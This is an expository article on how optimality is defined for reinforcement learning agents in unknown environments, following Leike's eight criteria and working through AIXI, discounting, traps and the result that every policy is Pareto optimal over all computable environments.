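# Optimality criteria for reinforcement learning agents in unknown environments, and why most of them fail

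## An agent that must learn its environment while acting in it

Reinforcement learning studies agents that learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as they can. The agent acts, the environment responds with an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent chooses its next action based on what has happened so far. General reinforcement learning is the branch of the theory that assumes as little as possible about the environment. The environment's responses may depend on the whole past, most of its workings may be hidden, and the agent may make mistakes it can never undo. The best-known agent in this branch is AIXI, an idealization that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000.

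An agent that knows its environment acts optimally if it takes the actions with the highest expected reward, and the only difficulty is computing them. It is much less clear what acting optimally means for an agent that must spend part of its time learning what environment it is in. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, listed eight candidate definitions and concluded that in the general setting only asymptotic optimality is both nontrivial and objective.

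### The interaction cycle

At each discrete time step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and then receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The sets of possible actions and percepts are finite. In Leike's example of a robot, the actions are motor movements and data packets, the observations come from cameras and other sensors, and the reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal. The history hₜ is the sequence a₁e₁a₂e₂… of all actions and percepts before step t.

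A policy π is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given the history. An environment ν assigns a probability to each possible next percept, given the history and the action the agent has just taken. Percepts may depend on anything in the past but never on future actions. The probability of any history is the product of the probabilities that π and ν assign at each step. The true environment, the one the agent is in, is denoted μ.

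*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes the agent and environment as two Turing machines, each with a private work tape and an output tape that the other reads. This setting is limited because it assumes that the agent is outside its environment and affects it only through its actions. That assumption holds for a chess program but not for a robot whose computer is part of the room it acts in.

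The agent does not know μ, but the theory assumes that μ belongs to a countable class M of environments. M is usually the set of all computable environments, those whose percept probabilities a program can calculate. Leike considers this a weak assumption, because current physical theories are computable and nothing suggests that the physical universe is not. The general reinforcement learning problem is then to find a policy that collects high expected reward in whichever member of M is the true environment. Leike deliberately leaves this statement vague about how much reward in one environment is worth giving up for more in another, and each of the eight criteria is an attempt to settle that question or avoid it.

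### Bandits, Markov decision processes and the general case

Most of the mathematical theory of reinforcement learning concerns narrower classes of environments. The simplest is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines in which the reward depends only on the arm the agent has just pulled. Even here the agent must choose between exploitation, pulling the arm with the best average reward so far, and exploration, pulling the arm it knows least about. A bad pull affects only the immediate reward, and the next pull starts from the same position.

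In a Markov decision process (MDP), the next percept depends only on the last observation and the current action. The observation contains everything relevant to the future, so it is called a state. Most Atari 2600 games can be treated as MDPs if the last four screen images count as one observation. A partially observable MDP also has states, but the agent receives only percepts that depend on them and has to remember what the current percept leaves out. Leike gives the example of a trip to the supermarket, where the shopper cannot see which items are missing at home.

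The general setting has no built-in states. A theorist can treat each history as a state, and in this sense every environment is a partially observable MDP with infinitely many states. But histories only grow, so no state occurs twice. The standard proofs for MDPs need states to recur, because the agent estimates an action's consequences by taking it many times in the same state. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) observe in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that theoretical results usually assume the agent visits every state infinitely often, which is true only in the simplest applications.

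The agent also gets no resets. A program that loses an Atari game can start the same game again, so it has little reason to be careful, but a robot that drives off a cliff may learn nothing further. The lack of resets undermines the optimality criteria more than any other feature of the general setting.

### Value, discounting and the effective horizon

An infinite sum of rewards may be infinite, and infinite sums are useless for comparing policies. Hutter's 2003 paper avoids the problem by giving the agent a finite lifetime of m steps. Leike uses a discount function instead, a sequence of weights γₜ ≥ 0 with a finite sum. Let Γₜ = γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂ + … be the weight that remains from step t onwards. The value of policy π in environment ν after history hₜ is

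V(π, ν, hₜ) = (1/Γₜ) · E(γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + …),

where E is the expectation over the futures that π and ν generate from hₜ. Division by Γₜ keeps every value between 0 and 1. When the history is empty, the notation V(π, ν) is enough.

The optimal value V*(ν, hₜ) is the highest value any policy can reach from hₜ in ν. One calculates it by alternately maximizing over actions and averaging over the percepts that may follow, starting with the next action. With bounded rewards and finitely many actions and percepts, every environment has at least one policy that attains the optimal value after every history. The reward at step k has weight γₖ regardless of the current step, so the agent has no reason to abandon a plan merely because time has passed.

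The effective horizon Hₜ(ε) measures how far ahead such an agent looks. It is the smallest number of steps k for which Γₜ₊ₖ/Γₜ ≤ ε, so rewards beyond it carry at most a fraction ε of the remaining weight. Two policies that behave alike for that many steps therefore differ in value by at most ε, whatever they do afterwards.

The most common choice is geometric discounting, γₜ = γᵗ for a constant γ below 1. The share of weight beyond the next k steps is then γᵏ. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, this share is about 0.052 after 28 steps and 0.047 after 29, so the effective horizon is 29 steps, no matter how long the agent has been running.

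Under power discounting, by contrast, the horizon grows. With γₜ = 1/t², the remaining weight Γₜ is close to 1/t, and the share beyond the next k steps is about t/(t + k). It falls to 0.05 when k reaches roughly 19t. At step 100 the agent looks some 1,900 steps ahead, and at step 10,000 some 190,000. There are intermediate cases, such as γₜ = e^(−√t)/√t, for which the same calculation gives a horizon of about 6√t + 9, or around 600 steps at step 10,000. (The formula in Leike's table lacks a factor of 2 in the leading term.)

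The length of the effective horizon matters because rewards can arrive late, so an agent may have to follow an alternative course of action for an entire horizon to find out what it is worth. If the horizon is bounded, so is the number of steps this takes. But if the horizon at time t is 19t, a single such experiment takes 19 times as long as the agent has been acting so far.

### Prior, mixture, posterior and AIXI

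A Bayesian agent starts with a prior w, which gives each environment ν in M a positive weight w(ν). The weights add up to 1. They must all be positive because no observation can raise a weight of zero. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), which presents a software demonstration of these agents, notes that what happens when a true hypothesis gets zero weight is informally called "Bayes Hell".

The mixture ξ is the weighted average of all the environments in the class, ξ = Σ w(ν)ν. Like each environment, it assigns probabilities to percepts, and these are the agent's predictions before it knows which environment it faces. A Bayes-optimal policy is one that maximizes value in ξ.

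As the history grows, the weights change. The posterior weight of ν after history hₜ is

w(ν | hₜ) = w(ν) · ν(hₜ)/ξ(hₜ),

where ν(hₜ) and ξ(hₜ) are the probabilities that ν and ξ give to the percepts in hₜ when the agent takes the actions in hₜ. Environments that predicted the percepts better than average gain weight and the others lose it. In a class of deterministic environments a single wrong prediction eliminates a candidate for good, whereas in a stochastic class an unlikely percept only lowers its weight. The value of a policy in the mixture is at every moment the average of its values in the individual environments, with the posterior weights.

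AIXI is the Bayes-optimal agent for one prior over a very large class of environments. Each environment ν gets a weight proportional to 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's starts with about a thousandth of its weight. The class contains all computable environments, along with some that a program can only approximate from below and that may stop producing percepts. To define AIXI, Hutter took the equations for the optimal policy in a known environment and replaced the unknown μ with the mixture ξ. He presented the result as a theory without adjustable parameters and argued that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". AIXI is incomputable. Its definition also covers a family of agents, one or more for each universal Turing machine, because the length of a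 program depends on the machine that runs it. For predicting a computable sequence, changing the machine adds at most a constant number of errors. Leike shows that there is no comparable guarantee for an agent that acts.

### What a Bayesian agent learns from its own actions

Bayesian agents do come with one strong guarantee of learning. Suppose that μ belongs to M and that the agent follows some policy π, any policy at all. Then, with probability 1,

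V(π, ξ, hₜ) − V(π, μ, hₜ) → 0 as t grows.

Leike calls this on-policy value convergence. The proof relies on the true environment μ having positive prior weight w(μ) in the mixture ξ, which means that ξ gives every event at least w(μ) times its true probability. A classical result then shows that the predictions of ξ and μ for the whole future merge, meaning that the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event shrinks to zero. The difference between the two values is at most this large, so it shrinks to zero too.

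The theorem requires that the same π appear in both terms and also generate the history. The agent learns to predict the results of its own actions, but its estimates of what would have happened under another policy may stay wrong forever. Suppose a bandit has two arms that pay 0.6 and 0.9 on average, and the agent expects only 0.5 from the second. If it keeps pulling the first arm, its forecasts for that arm become very accurate, but it never receives a percept that would correct its estimate for the second. The theorem concerns V(π, μ, hₜ) and does not bound how far this falls below V*(μ, hₜ). A Bayes-optimal agent explores when exploration has positive expected value under its prior, but in general classes this can be too little, as the section on asymptotic optimality explains.

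### Traps and the two-action example

If the agent could always return to where it was, exploration would only lose it some reward along the way. But the agent may enter a trap, a part of the environment that it cannot leave and where, even with the best policy, its reward stays lower than it could have been elsewhere.

Theorists who work with MDPs usually exclude traps by assumption, and two such assumptions are common. An environment with states is ergodic if, under every policy, the expected time to get from any state to any other is finite. It is weakly communicating, in Leike's usage, if for any two states some policy makes this expected time finite. For example, suppose a door connects two rooms. An agent that never opens the door never reaches the other room, so the environment is not ergodic, but it is weakly communicating because some policy takes the agent through the door in each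 direction. If the door opens from one side only, the environment is neither, and the room the agent cannot leave is a trap if it offers less reward. The class of all computable environments includes many with such traps, and the agent has no way to recognize them in advance.

The smallest case that shows the consequences has two environments and two actions, α and β. Leike takes it from Hutter's later book. In environment μ₁, taking α in the first step gives reward 0 forever, and taking β gives reward 1 forever. In μ₂ the rewards are swapped. No action after the first step changes the reward.

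| First action | Reward in μ₁, from then on | Reward in μ₂, from then on |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0 | 1 |
| β | 1 | 0 |

The optimal value at the start is 1 in both environments. A policy that takes α with probability p has value 1 − p in μ₁ and p in μ₂, so its value is at most 1/2 in at least one of them. Learning does not help, because when the first reward reveals the true environment, the agent has already made the only decision that matters. An agent with prior weight 1/2 on each environment has an expected value of 1/2 whichever action it takes, while an agent told beforehand which environment it is in would get 1. On-policy convergence still holds in this example. From the second step on, an agent in the trap correctly predicts that all its future rewards will be zero.

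An agent that has to be ready for every computable environment cannot count on a warning, because warnings are regularities of particular environments. The example is therefore relevant to such an agent, even if it seems contrived because real situations usually offer some warning. The recoverability condition, discussed in the section on sublinear regret, is one way to rule out such cases.

### Eight criteria and three questions

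Here are the eight criteria in Leike's order. In formulas where t grows, π and μ together generate the history hₜ.

1. Maximal reward: the agent receives the highest possible reward in every step. Formula: rₜ = 1 for all t.

2. Optimal policy: the agent does as well as any policy could in the true environment, after every history. Formula: V(π, μ, h) = V*(μ, h) for all h.

3. Pareto optimality: no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and better in at least one. Formula: there is no π′ with V(π′, ν) ≥ V(π, ν) for all ν in M and V(π′, ρ) > V(π, ρ) for some ρ in M.

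4. Balanced Pareto optimality: gains and losses against any other policy, weighted by a prior and added up over the class, never come out negative. Formula: Σ w(ν) · (V(π, ν) − V(π′, ν)) ≥ 0 for all π′.

5. Bayes optimality: the policy has the highest possible value in some mixture, after every history. Formula: V(π, ξ, h) = V*(ξ, h) for all h.

6. Probably approximately correct (PAC) performance: for any tolerance ε and any risk δ there is a time t₀(ε, δ) after which the policy stays within ε of the optimal value, except with a probability smaller than δ. Formula: P(V*(μ, hₜ) − V(π, μ, hₜ) < ε for all t ≥ t₀(ε, δ)) > 1 − δ.

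7. Asymptotic optimality: the policy's value approaches the optimal value in the long run, with no deadline. Formula: V*(μ, hₜ) − V(π, μ, hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞.

8. Sublinear regret: the reward the agent forfeits, compared with the best policy for the true environment, becomes negligible per step. Formula: Rₘ/m → 0 as m → ∞, where the regret Rₘ is the highest expected sum r₁ + … + rₘ that any policy achieves in μ, minus the expected sum under π. These sums are undiscounted.

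Pareto optimality, balanced Pareto optimality and Bayes optimality compare policies across the whole class M. The remaining five criteria concern only the true environment. Since the agent does not know which environment that is, a policy is guaranteed to meet one of these five only if it meets it in every member of M. Balanced Pareto optimality is judged by value from the first step, so early losses count in full. Asymptotic optimality compares the policy at each step with the best the agent can still achieve from its present history, so a policy can satisfy it despite any finite stretch of bad behaviour.

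An optimality criterion helps in choosing among policies only if some policies meet it and others fail. Its verdict should also not depend on the choice of prior, because a class as large as the computable environments has no obviously neutral one. If the same policy is optimal under one prior and performs badly under another, the criterion measures the prior at least as much as the policy.

The answers can change with the class of environments. For bandits, it is easy to write down a policy that is close to optimal in the long run, and research concentrates on the constants in the guarantees. The class of all computable environments includes some with traps and some where situations never repeat, so even showing that such a policy exists requires a proof.

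## Maximal reward and the optimal policy for the true environment

Maximal reward and the optimal policy are the two most demanding criteria on Leike's list. Both fail in the general setting, because maximal reward depends on how much reward the environment makes available, and following the optimal policy requires knowledge that a learning agent does not have.

### Reward 1 at every step

Leike rejects maximal reward as a criterion because there may be no action to which the environment responds with the maximal reward. The simplest example is an environment that gives a reward of 0 whatever the agent does. Every policy fails the criterion there, including the best one, so we can't learn anything about the agent from its failure.

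Chance has the same effect in more generous environments. Suppose a slot machine's left arm pays 1 on 70% of pulls, its right arm pays 1 on 50%, and both otherwise pay 0. An agent that knows these rates and always pulls left does as well as any agent can. Its probability of getting reward 1 on all of the first ten pulls is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, and its probability of getting reward 1 on every pull forever is zero.

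The criterion also depends on the units of reward. Leike points out that multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, does not change which policies are optimal. But if a policy collects reward 1 at every step and all rewards are then halved, it collects 1/2 and fails the criterion, even though it is as good as before. The criterion is useful only where a perfect score is known to be attainable, for instance when the agent earns 1 for each correct prediction of a sequence whose rule it already knows.

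### The best policy for one environment

The second criterion requires the agent to achieve the highest attainable value, V*, after every history, rather than the highest conceivable reward. In the environment that gives no reward, V* is 0 and every policy is optimal. For the slot machine, V* is 0.7, and an agent that always pulls left is optimal no matter how often the arm pays nothing.

*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves that for any one fixed environment, some policy meets this criterion. Without discounting, there may be no best policy. In one of the paper's examples, the agent can collect a single reward at a time of its choosing, and the reward grows from 1/2 at once to 2/3 after one step, 3/4 after two and 4/5 after three. With γ = 0.9, the discounted rewards are 0.5, 0.6, 0.608 and 0.583, and they keep falling after that, so the best policy waits two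 steps. Without discounting, waiting one more step always raises the reward, so no policy is best, and an agent that always waits never collects anything.

The words "after every history" also matter, mostly for nearly optimal policies. A policy with exactly the optimal value at the start also takes optimal actions after every history it can reach. Leike notes that a policy that is nearly optimal at the start may not remain so. With γ = 0.9, a policy that acts optimally for 29 steps and then earns no reward is within 0.05 of the optimal value at the start, although its value from step 30 on is the lowest possible. Criteria that accept approximate success must therefore also cover the value at later steps.

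An agent can be optimal in one environment by luck. An agent that always pulls the left arm, whatever the results, is optimal at the slot machine above, but it would still pull left if the arms were swapped. Any deterministic policy is the only optimal one in some environment, such as one that pays 1 whenever the agent takes the action the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. Optimality in μ therefore depends on how well a policy fits μ. Hutter makes a similar point about agents that act on an estimate of μ in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*. A policy based on a closer estimate than the mixture ξ does better in μ because it is tailored to μ, and it probably does worse in other environments.

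### No policy is optimal throughout a class

An agent that does not know μ would need a policy that is optimal in every environment in M, and the two-action example shows that such a policy may not exist. A policy that takes α with probability p has value 1 − p in one environment and p in the other. These values add up to 1 for every p, but the values of a policy optimal in both environments would add up to 2.

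Randomizing only moves the loss from one environment to the other. Both environments are computable, so the proof applies to every class that contains all computable environments.

Some narrower classes do have a policy that is optimal in every member. A class has such a policy if, after every history, at least one action is optimal in all members, because the policy can always take such an action. If there is a history after which no such action exists, then whatever a policy does next is suboptimal in some member. The class of all slot machines whose left arm is the better one meets the condition, since the agent can always pull the left arm without knowing any payout rates. The condition also holds trivially if M has only one member, which means that the agent knows its environment. Hutter gives blackjack as an example of a known environment and driving a car as an example of an unknown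 one.

A theorem of Hutter's puts a number on what the agent loses by not knowing its environment. For any prior w with mixture ξ,

V*(ξ) ≤ Σ w(ν) · V*(ν).

The left side is the best average value that a single policy can reach across the class, and the right side is the average value for an agent that learns which environment it is in before it acts. The two sides are equal at the start of the interaction exactly when one policy is optimal in every environment in the class. In the two-action example with equal weights, the left side is 1/2 and the right side is 1.

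### The cost of learning without traps

The first action in that example is irrevocable, but the same proof works without such a trap. Suppose the agent faces one of two slot machines. On machine L, the left arm always gives reward 1 and the right arm always gives reward 0. On machine R, the arms are swapped. The agent learns which machine it has after one pull, and a wrong first pull loses only the reward of that step.

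Under geometric discounting, the first step carries a share 1 − γ of the total weight. If the agent pulls left first with probability p and uses the better arm from then on, it loses (1 − p)(1 − γ) at machine L and p(1 − γ) at machine R. These losses add up to 1 − γ, so the agent loses at least (1 − γ)/2 at one of the machines. With γ = 0.9 this is 0.05, a tenth of the corresponding loss in the two-action example. The loss shrinks as the agent becomes more patient, but it is positive for every γ below 1. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) explains more generally that an agent in an unknown environment must spend some time exploring, so it cannot play the optimal policy immediately.

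After the first pull, this agent is optimal at either machine. Now suppose the payouts are random, with the better arm paying 1 on 70% of pulls and the other arm on 50%. The left arm is better at machine L and the right arm at machine R. Any finite record of pulls and payouts can occur at either machine. After any such record, the optimal policy for L pulls left and the optimal policy for R pulls right, so no single policy is optimal at both, however long the record.

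The agent can still become almost certain which machine it has. But the criterion applies to every history, including misleading ones, such as fifty pulls in a row on which the better arm pays nothing. PAC performance and asymptotic optimality are less strict, because they apply only to histories that the policy and the true environment generate together, and they permit failures whose probability is small or zero.

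In a large class of environments, an agent can lose all the achievable reward even without traps. For any computable deterministic policy π, Lattimore and Hutter construct an environment that gives reward 0 when the agent takes the action π would take and 1 otherwise. After every history, the optimal value is 1 and the value of π is 0. There are no traps, since the agent can always get a reward of 1 with its next action. The environment is computable because π is, so it belongs to the class of all computable environments. The construction requires the environment to calculate the agent's next action, so it does not cover policies that choose actions at random.

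### Most environments, or the worst one

When no policy is optimal in every environment, a policy that is optimal in most of them, as measured by the agent's beliefs, can still do worse than acting at random. *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (2022) gives an example in which the agent can stay or switch. Staying always gives a reward of 0. Switching gives a reward of 1 in one environment, which has probability 1 − ε, and −c in the other, which has probability ε. The policy that always switches is optimal with probability 1 − ε, but its expected reward per step is (1 − ε) − εc, which is negative if c is greater than 1/ε − 1. An agent that chooses at random switches only half the time, so its expected loss is then half as large.

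For ε = 0.01 and c = 199, constant switching loses 1 per step on average, random choice loses 1/2, and staying loses nothing. These rewards lie outside the range from 0 to 1, but rescaling them would not change the order. So a policy can be optimal with probability 99% and still be a bad choice, because that probability does not measure how much the agent loses in the remaining 1% of cases.

A more cautious proposal is to rank policies by their lowest value in any environment of the class. This gives sensible results in small classes. In the two-action example, the top-ranked policy takes α with probability 1/2, which guarantees a value of 1/2 in both environments. No other policy guarantees as much.

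For the class of all computable environments, however, the criterion ranks all policies equally. The class contains the environment ν₀ that always gives reward 0, so V(π, ν₀) = 0 for every policy π. Since no value is below 0, every policy's lowest value over the class is exactly 0. Removing ν₀ does not help, because the class also contains environments that always give reward 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so the guaranteed value of every policy is still 0.

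The obvious repair is to rank policies by their largest shortfall, V*(ν) − V(π, ν), so that environments in which the agent can achieve nothing no longer count. But then no policy ranks above an agent that tosses a fair coin at every step and learns nothing. The proof is short for two actions and geometric discounting:

1. Given any policy π, write down a sequence of actions. At each step, choose the action that π is less likely to take if it has followed the sequence so far.
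2. Let the environment pay 1 for as long as the agent keeps to the sequence, and 0 forever after its first departure. The optimal value is 1. (If the infinite sequence is not computable, a program can store a long initial piece of it, and the steps beyond that piece carry hardly any weight.)
3. The probability that π still follows the sequence at step k is at most 1/2ᵏ. Adding up the discounted rewards gives π a value of at most (1 − γ)/(2 − γ). With γ = 0.9 this is 1/11, so the largest shortfall of π is at least 10/11.
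4. In any environment, the coin-tossing agent matches the first k actions of an optimal policy with probability 1/2ᵏ, so at step k it expects at least that fraction of the optimal policy's reward. Its shortfall is therefore never more than 10/11.

For every policy, the class contains an environment designed to make that policy fail. If the first wrong action lowers the reward forever, the agent cannot recover by learning from it.

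*On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) uses "worst case" in another sense, for the worst that the agent may already have done in a single environment. The worst-case optimal value is the long-run average reward that the agent can still attain with certainty after any finite sequence of actions. At the slot machine with rates of 70% and 50%, this is 0.7, because no pull reduces the rewards available later. The paper proves that, for any countable set of environments that meet a stability condition, a single policy reaches the worst-case optimal value in all of them. This is possible because the standard requires only the reward that is still attainable after irreversible mistakes. In μ₁ of the two-action example, the value is 0, since the agent may already have taken α, so every policy reaches it.

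### The optimal value as a yardstick

The optimal value V* is a useful benchmark even though no agent can be sure of attaining it. Hutter calls the policy that knows μ in advance "infeasible" but still measures other policies by how close they come to its value. The agent does not need to know V* for this, because a theorist proves a bound on the difference V*(μ, hₜ) − V(π, μ, hₜ) that holds for every μ in the class.

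PAC performance and asymptotic optimality are both conditions on the difference between the optimal value in the true environment μ and the value the agent achieves there. In a finite class of deterministic environments, an agent can eliminate this difference. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) presents an algorithm that behaves optimally from some time T onwards. Regret also compares the agent with the best policy for μ, but it uses undiscounted reward. Leike points out that the best policy by that measure need not be the one that maximizes discounted value.

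*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), which studies an agent called AIQI, also compares the agent's value with V* and calls the difference the "global optimality gap". One of its lemmas bounds the gap after a given history by a one-step gap plus γ times the expected gap one step later. Applying the lemma repeatedly bounds the whole gap in terms of one-step gaps alone.

The gap also closes if the agent takes α in μ₁, because V* is 0 once the agent is in the trap. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls this a serious weakness of criteria that judge an agent along its own history. An agent that knew the optimal policy from the beginning might have had an entirely different history, and the learner's loss compared with that agent may be huge. Regret includes this loss because it compares total rewards from the first step.

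## Pareto optimality

No policy is best in every environment of a large class, so Pareto optimality sets a weaker requirement. A policy π′ dominates π in the class M if it does at least as well as π in every environment in M and better in at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal in M if no policy dominates it. The term comes from economics, where an allocation of goods is Pareto optimal if nobody can gain unless someone else loses.

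Traps do not prevent an agent from meeting this criterion. In the two-action example, any policy's values in the two environments add up to 1, so no policy can do better than another in one environment without doing worse in the other. Every policy is therefore Pareto optimal. In some other classes of environments, the criterion rules out some policies.

### A class in which the criterion excludes policies

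In the earlier example of the deterministic slot machines L and R, the left arm always pays on L and the right arm always pays on R. With γ = 0.9, pulling the wrong arm first lowers the agent's value by 0.1.

| Policy | Value at L | Value at R | Pareto optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left first, then the better arm | 1 | 0.9 | yes |
| Right first, then the better arm | 0.9 | 1 | yes |
| Random first pull, then the better arm | 0.95 | 0.95 | yes |
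| Always left | 1 | 0 | no |
| Random at every pull | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |

An agent that always pulls left does as well at L as one that pulls left first and then uses the better arm, but much worse at R. More generally, the first reward reveals which machine the agent faces, so any policy that may still pull the worse arm afterwards is dominated by one that makes the same first pull and then uses the better arm. Policies that always use the better arm from the second pull on have values at L and R that add up to 1.9. No policy has a higher sum, so none dominates them. In this class, a policy is therefore Pareto optimal exactly when it always uses the better arm from the second pull on, whichever arm it pulls first.

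### Why Bayes-optimal policies are Pareto optimal

In 2002 Hutter proved that a policy with the highest value in a mixture ξ is Pareto optimal in the class over which ξ is taken. The proof needs only the fact that values in a mixture are weighted averages:

V(π, ξ) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν).

Suppose π has the highest value in ξ and some π′ dominates it. Then every term of the sum is at least as large for π′ as for π. The term for ρ, an environment in which π′ does better, is strictly larger because the weight w(ρ) is positive. So V(π′, ξ) > V(π, ξ), which contradicts the assumption about π.

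The weights have to be positive. If an agent puts weight 1 on L and weight 0 on R, always pulling left has value 1 in its mixture, the highest possible, even though pulling left first and then using the better arm dominates it. With weight 0.99 on L and 0.01 on R, always pulling left has value 0.99 and the dominating policy has value 0.999.

The theorem places no conditions on the class. The environments may have traps and depend on the whole past, so the theorem covers AIXI. Hutter regarded Pareto optimality as necessary for an agent that aims to be optimal, and noted that in practice one might accept a small loss in a few environments for a large gain in many others. But his theorem does not show how many other policies are also Pareto optimal.

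### In the class of all computable environments, every policy qualifies

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every policy is Pareto optimal in any class that contains all computable environments. The proof for deterministic policies is as follows.

1. Suppose that π is not Pareto optimal. Then some rival π′ dominates it and has a higher value than π in at least one environment.
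2. Two policies with different values must at some point act differently. Let h′ be the shortest history that both policies can produce and after which they choose different actions, and let k be the step at which they part.
3. Construct an environment σ that replays the percepts of h′ during the first k − 1 steps, whatever the agent does. If the agent's action at step k is the one π takes after h′, σ pays 1 forever. After any other action it pays 0 forever.
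4. Run both policies in σ. They act alike until step k and collect the same rewards on the way. From step k on, π receives 1 at every step and π′ receives 0, so the value of π′ is lower by Γₖ/Γ₁, the share of the total weight that remains at step k.
5. Since σ is computable, it belongs to the class. The rival does worse than π in a member of the class and therefore does not dominate it, which contradicts the assumption.

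With γ = 0.9, the first step carries 0.1 of the weight, the second 0.09, and all later steps together 0.81. If the policies first differ at step 3, the rival loses 0.81. If both replayed rewards are 1/2, π then has a value of 0.905 in σ and the rival has 0.095. If the policies first differ at step 50, the rival loses only about 0.006, but it still does not dominate π, because a dominating policy cannot have a lower value than π in any environment.

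The rival's loss in σ is also at least as large as its gain in any other environment. The two policies act alike for the first k − 1 steps in every environment, so their values never differ by more than Γₖ/Γ₁. Preferring the rival therefore requires treating some environments as more important than others. Balanced Pareto optimality, the weighted version of the criterion, uses a prior to weight them.

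Leike and Hutter call environments like σ "buddy environments" of π. A policy usually needs many of them, because each is built against a particular rival policy. For example, the agent that always pulls left is not Pareto optimal when the class contains only L and R. Suppose we add an environment T₁ that gives a reward of 0 on the first pull, then 1 forever if the second pull is left and 0 forever if it is right. An agent that switches to the right arm after one failure does worse in T₁ than the agent that always pulls left. But an agent that switches only after two failures does as well as the always-left agent in T₁ and L, and better in R, where its value is 0.81.

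Adding T₂, which gives reward 0 on the first two pulls and rewards a left pull on the third, blocks this rival as well. If the class contains such an environment Tₙ for every number n of initial failures, always pulling left is Pareto optimal. Whenever a rival stops pulling left, the next left pull would have brought a reward of 1 forever in some Tₙ. The class of all computable environments contains every Tₙ.

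Traps make the loss larger, but the proof works without them. Suppose σ gives a reward of 1 only once, at step k, for the action that π takes, and 0 at every later step regardless of what the agent does. A wrong action at step k then loses a single reward and has no later effect. With γ = 0.9 and k = 3, the rival still loses 0.081, so it does not dominate π. Assuming that agents can recover from their mistakes therefore does not make Pareto optimality selective.

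### What the class has to contain

The theorem applies to incomputable policies, including AIXI, because the environment σ depends on π only through the action π takes after h′. A program for σ can store that action and the finite list of percepts in h′. Such a program exists even if no program computes π, and the proof does not require anyone to know how to find it. By contrast, the environment that Lattimore and Hutter construct against a given policy has to calculate every action of that policy, so it is computable only if the policy is.

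Every policy is still Pareto optimal if the class is restricted from all computable environments to deterministic ones with finitely many states. As Leike and Hutter remark, σ is a partially observable MDP with finitely many states. It needs one state for each of the first k steps, one for reward 1 forever and one for reward 0 forever. A percept may not reveal the current state, because the replayed history can contain the same percept several times.

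Leike extended the theorem in 2016 to policies that choose their actions at random. Two random policies may both be able to take every action after every history, so the proof compares probabilities. It takes the shortest history h′ after which the policies' probabilities differ, and an action α that π is more likely to take there than π′. The environment replays the percepts of h′ and pays 1 forever if the agent takes the actions of h′ followed by α, and otherwise 0 forever from step k on. (Leike's definition checks only the action at step k. It has to check the earlier ones as well, because a random policy can arrive at step k by other actions, after which the rival may be the more likely to take α.)

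The rival then loses the difference between the two probabilities of α, multiplied by the probability that the agent takes the actions of h′ and by Γₖ/Γ₁. For example, suppose π takes α at step 3 with probability 0.6 and the rival does so with probability 0.5, and each policy has a probability of 1/4 of taking the two earlier actions together. With γ = 0.9, the rival loses 0.1 · 0.25 · 0.81, or about 0.02.

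Hutter's 2002 theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal still holds, but every other policy is Pareto optimal too, including one that repeats a single action forever and one that chooses actions by tossing a coin. Pareto optimality may still be necessary for a policy to be optimal, but because every policy has it, it gives no reason to prefer one policy to another.

### Prediction, where actions do not change the data

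In sequence prediction, unlike in the general problem, the agent's choices don't affect what it observes next. In *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, Hutter considers a predictor that chooses an action before each symbol of a sequence and then incurs a loss that depends on the action and the symbol. A predictor that minimizes expected loss under a mixture is also Pareto optimal, by the same proof as for agents.

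In this setting, Pareto optimality can exclude predictors even if the class contains all computable sequences. In one of Hutter's examples, a dealer throws dice with black and white faces, and the player stakes $3 on a colour and gets back $5 if it comes up. Suppose the player can also place the same bet with a bookmaker who returns only $4. A player who ever uses the bookmaker is dominated by one who places the same bets with the dealer. The dice fall the same way for both players, so the one who uses only the dealer never does worse, and earns $1 more whenever a bet that the other placed with the bookmaker wins. This argument fails for an agent in the general setting, because the class also contains an environment in which choosing the dealer over the bookmaker at that point ends all winnings forever.

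In a smaller class, the criterion can exclude forecasts too. Suppose a coin comes up heads with probability 0.3 or 0.6, and the predictor has to say how likely heads is. If the measure is squared distance from the true probability, a predictor that forecasts 0.8 is not Pareto optimal, because 0.6 is closer to both possibilities. The criterion allows any forecast between 0.3 and 0.6, because moving it closer to one possibility moves it away from the other.

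Hutter points out that a mixture can fail to be Pareto optimal under some measures of performance, such as the absolute difference between predicted and true probabilities, but never under a measure of expected loss. He took his positive results as evidence that mixture-based predictors are distinctive.

Even in prediction problems, Pareto optimality sometimes excludes no predictor. In the same paper, Hutter constructs a class with one environment for each string of n bits, in which each symbol is somewhat more likely than not to match the corresponding bit. Every predictor makes n/2 errors in n steps when averaged over all 2ⁿ environments. A dominating predictor would have to make fewer errors on average, so no predictor dominates another in this class. Pareto optimality excludes a predictor only if the losses or the class make some of its choices wasteful in every environment, like the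 bets with the second bookmaker.

### Admissibility in statistics

Statisticians have long used the same criterion, which they call admissibility. They judge a decision rule, such as a method of estimating an unknown quantity θ from data, by its risk, the expected loss for each possible value of θ. A rule is admissible if no other rule has a risk at least as low for every θ and lower for some θ. The possible values of θ correspond to the environments in M, and the rules to policies.

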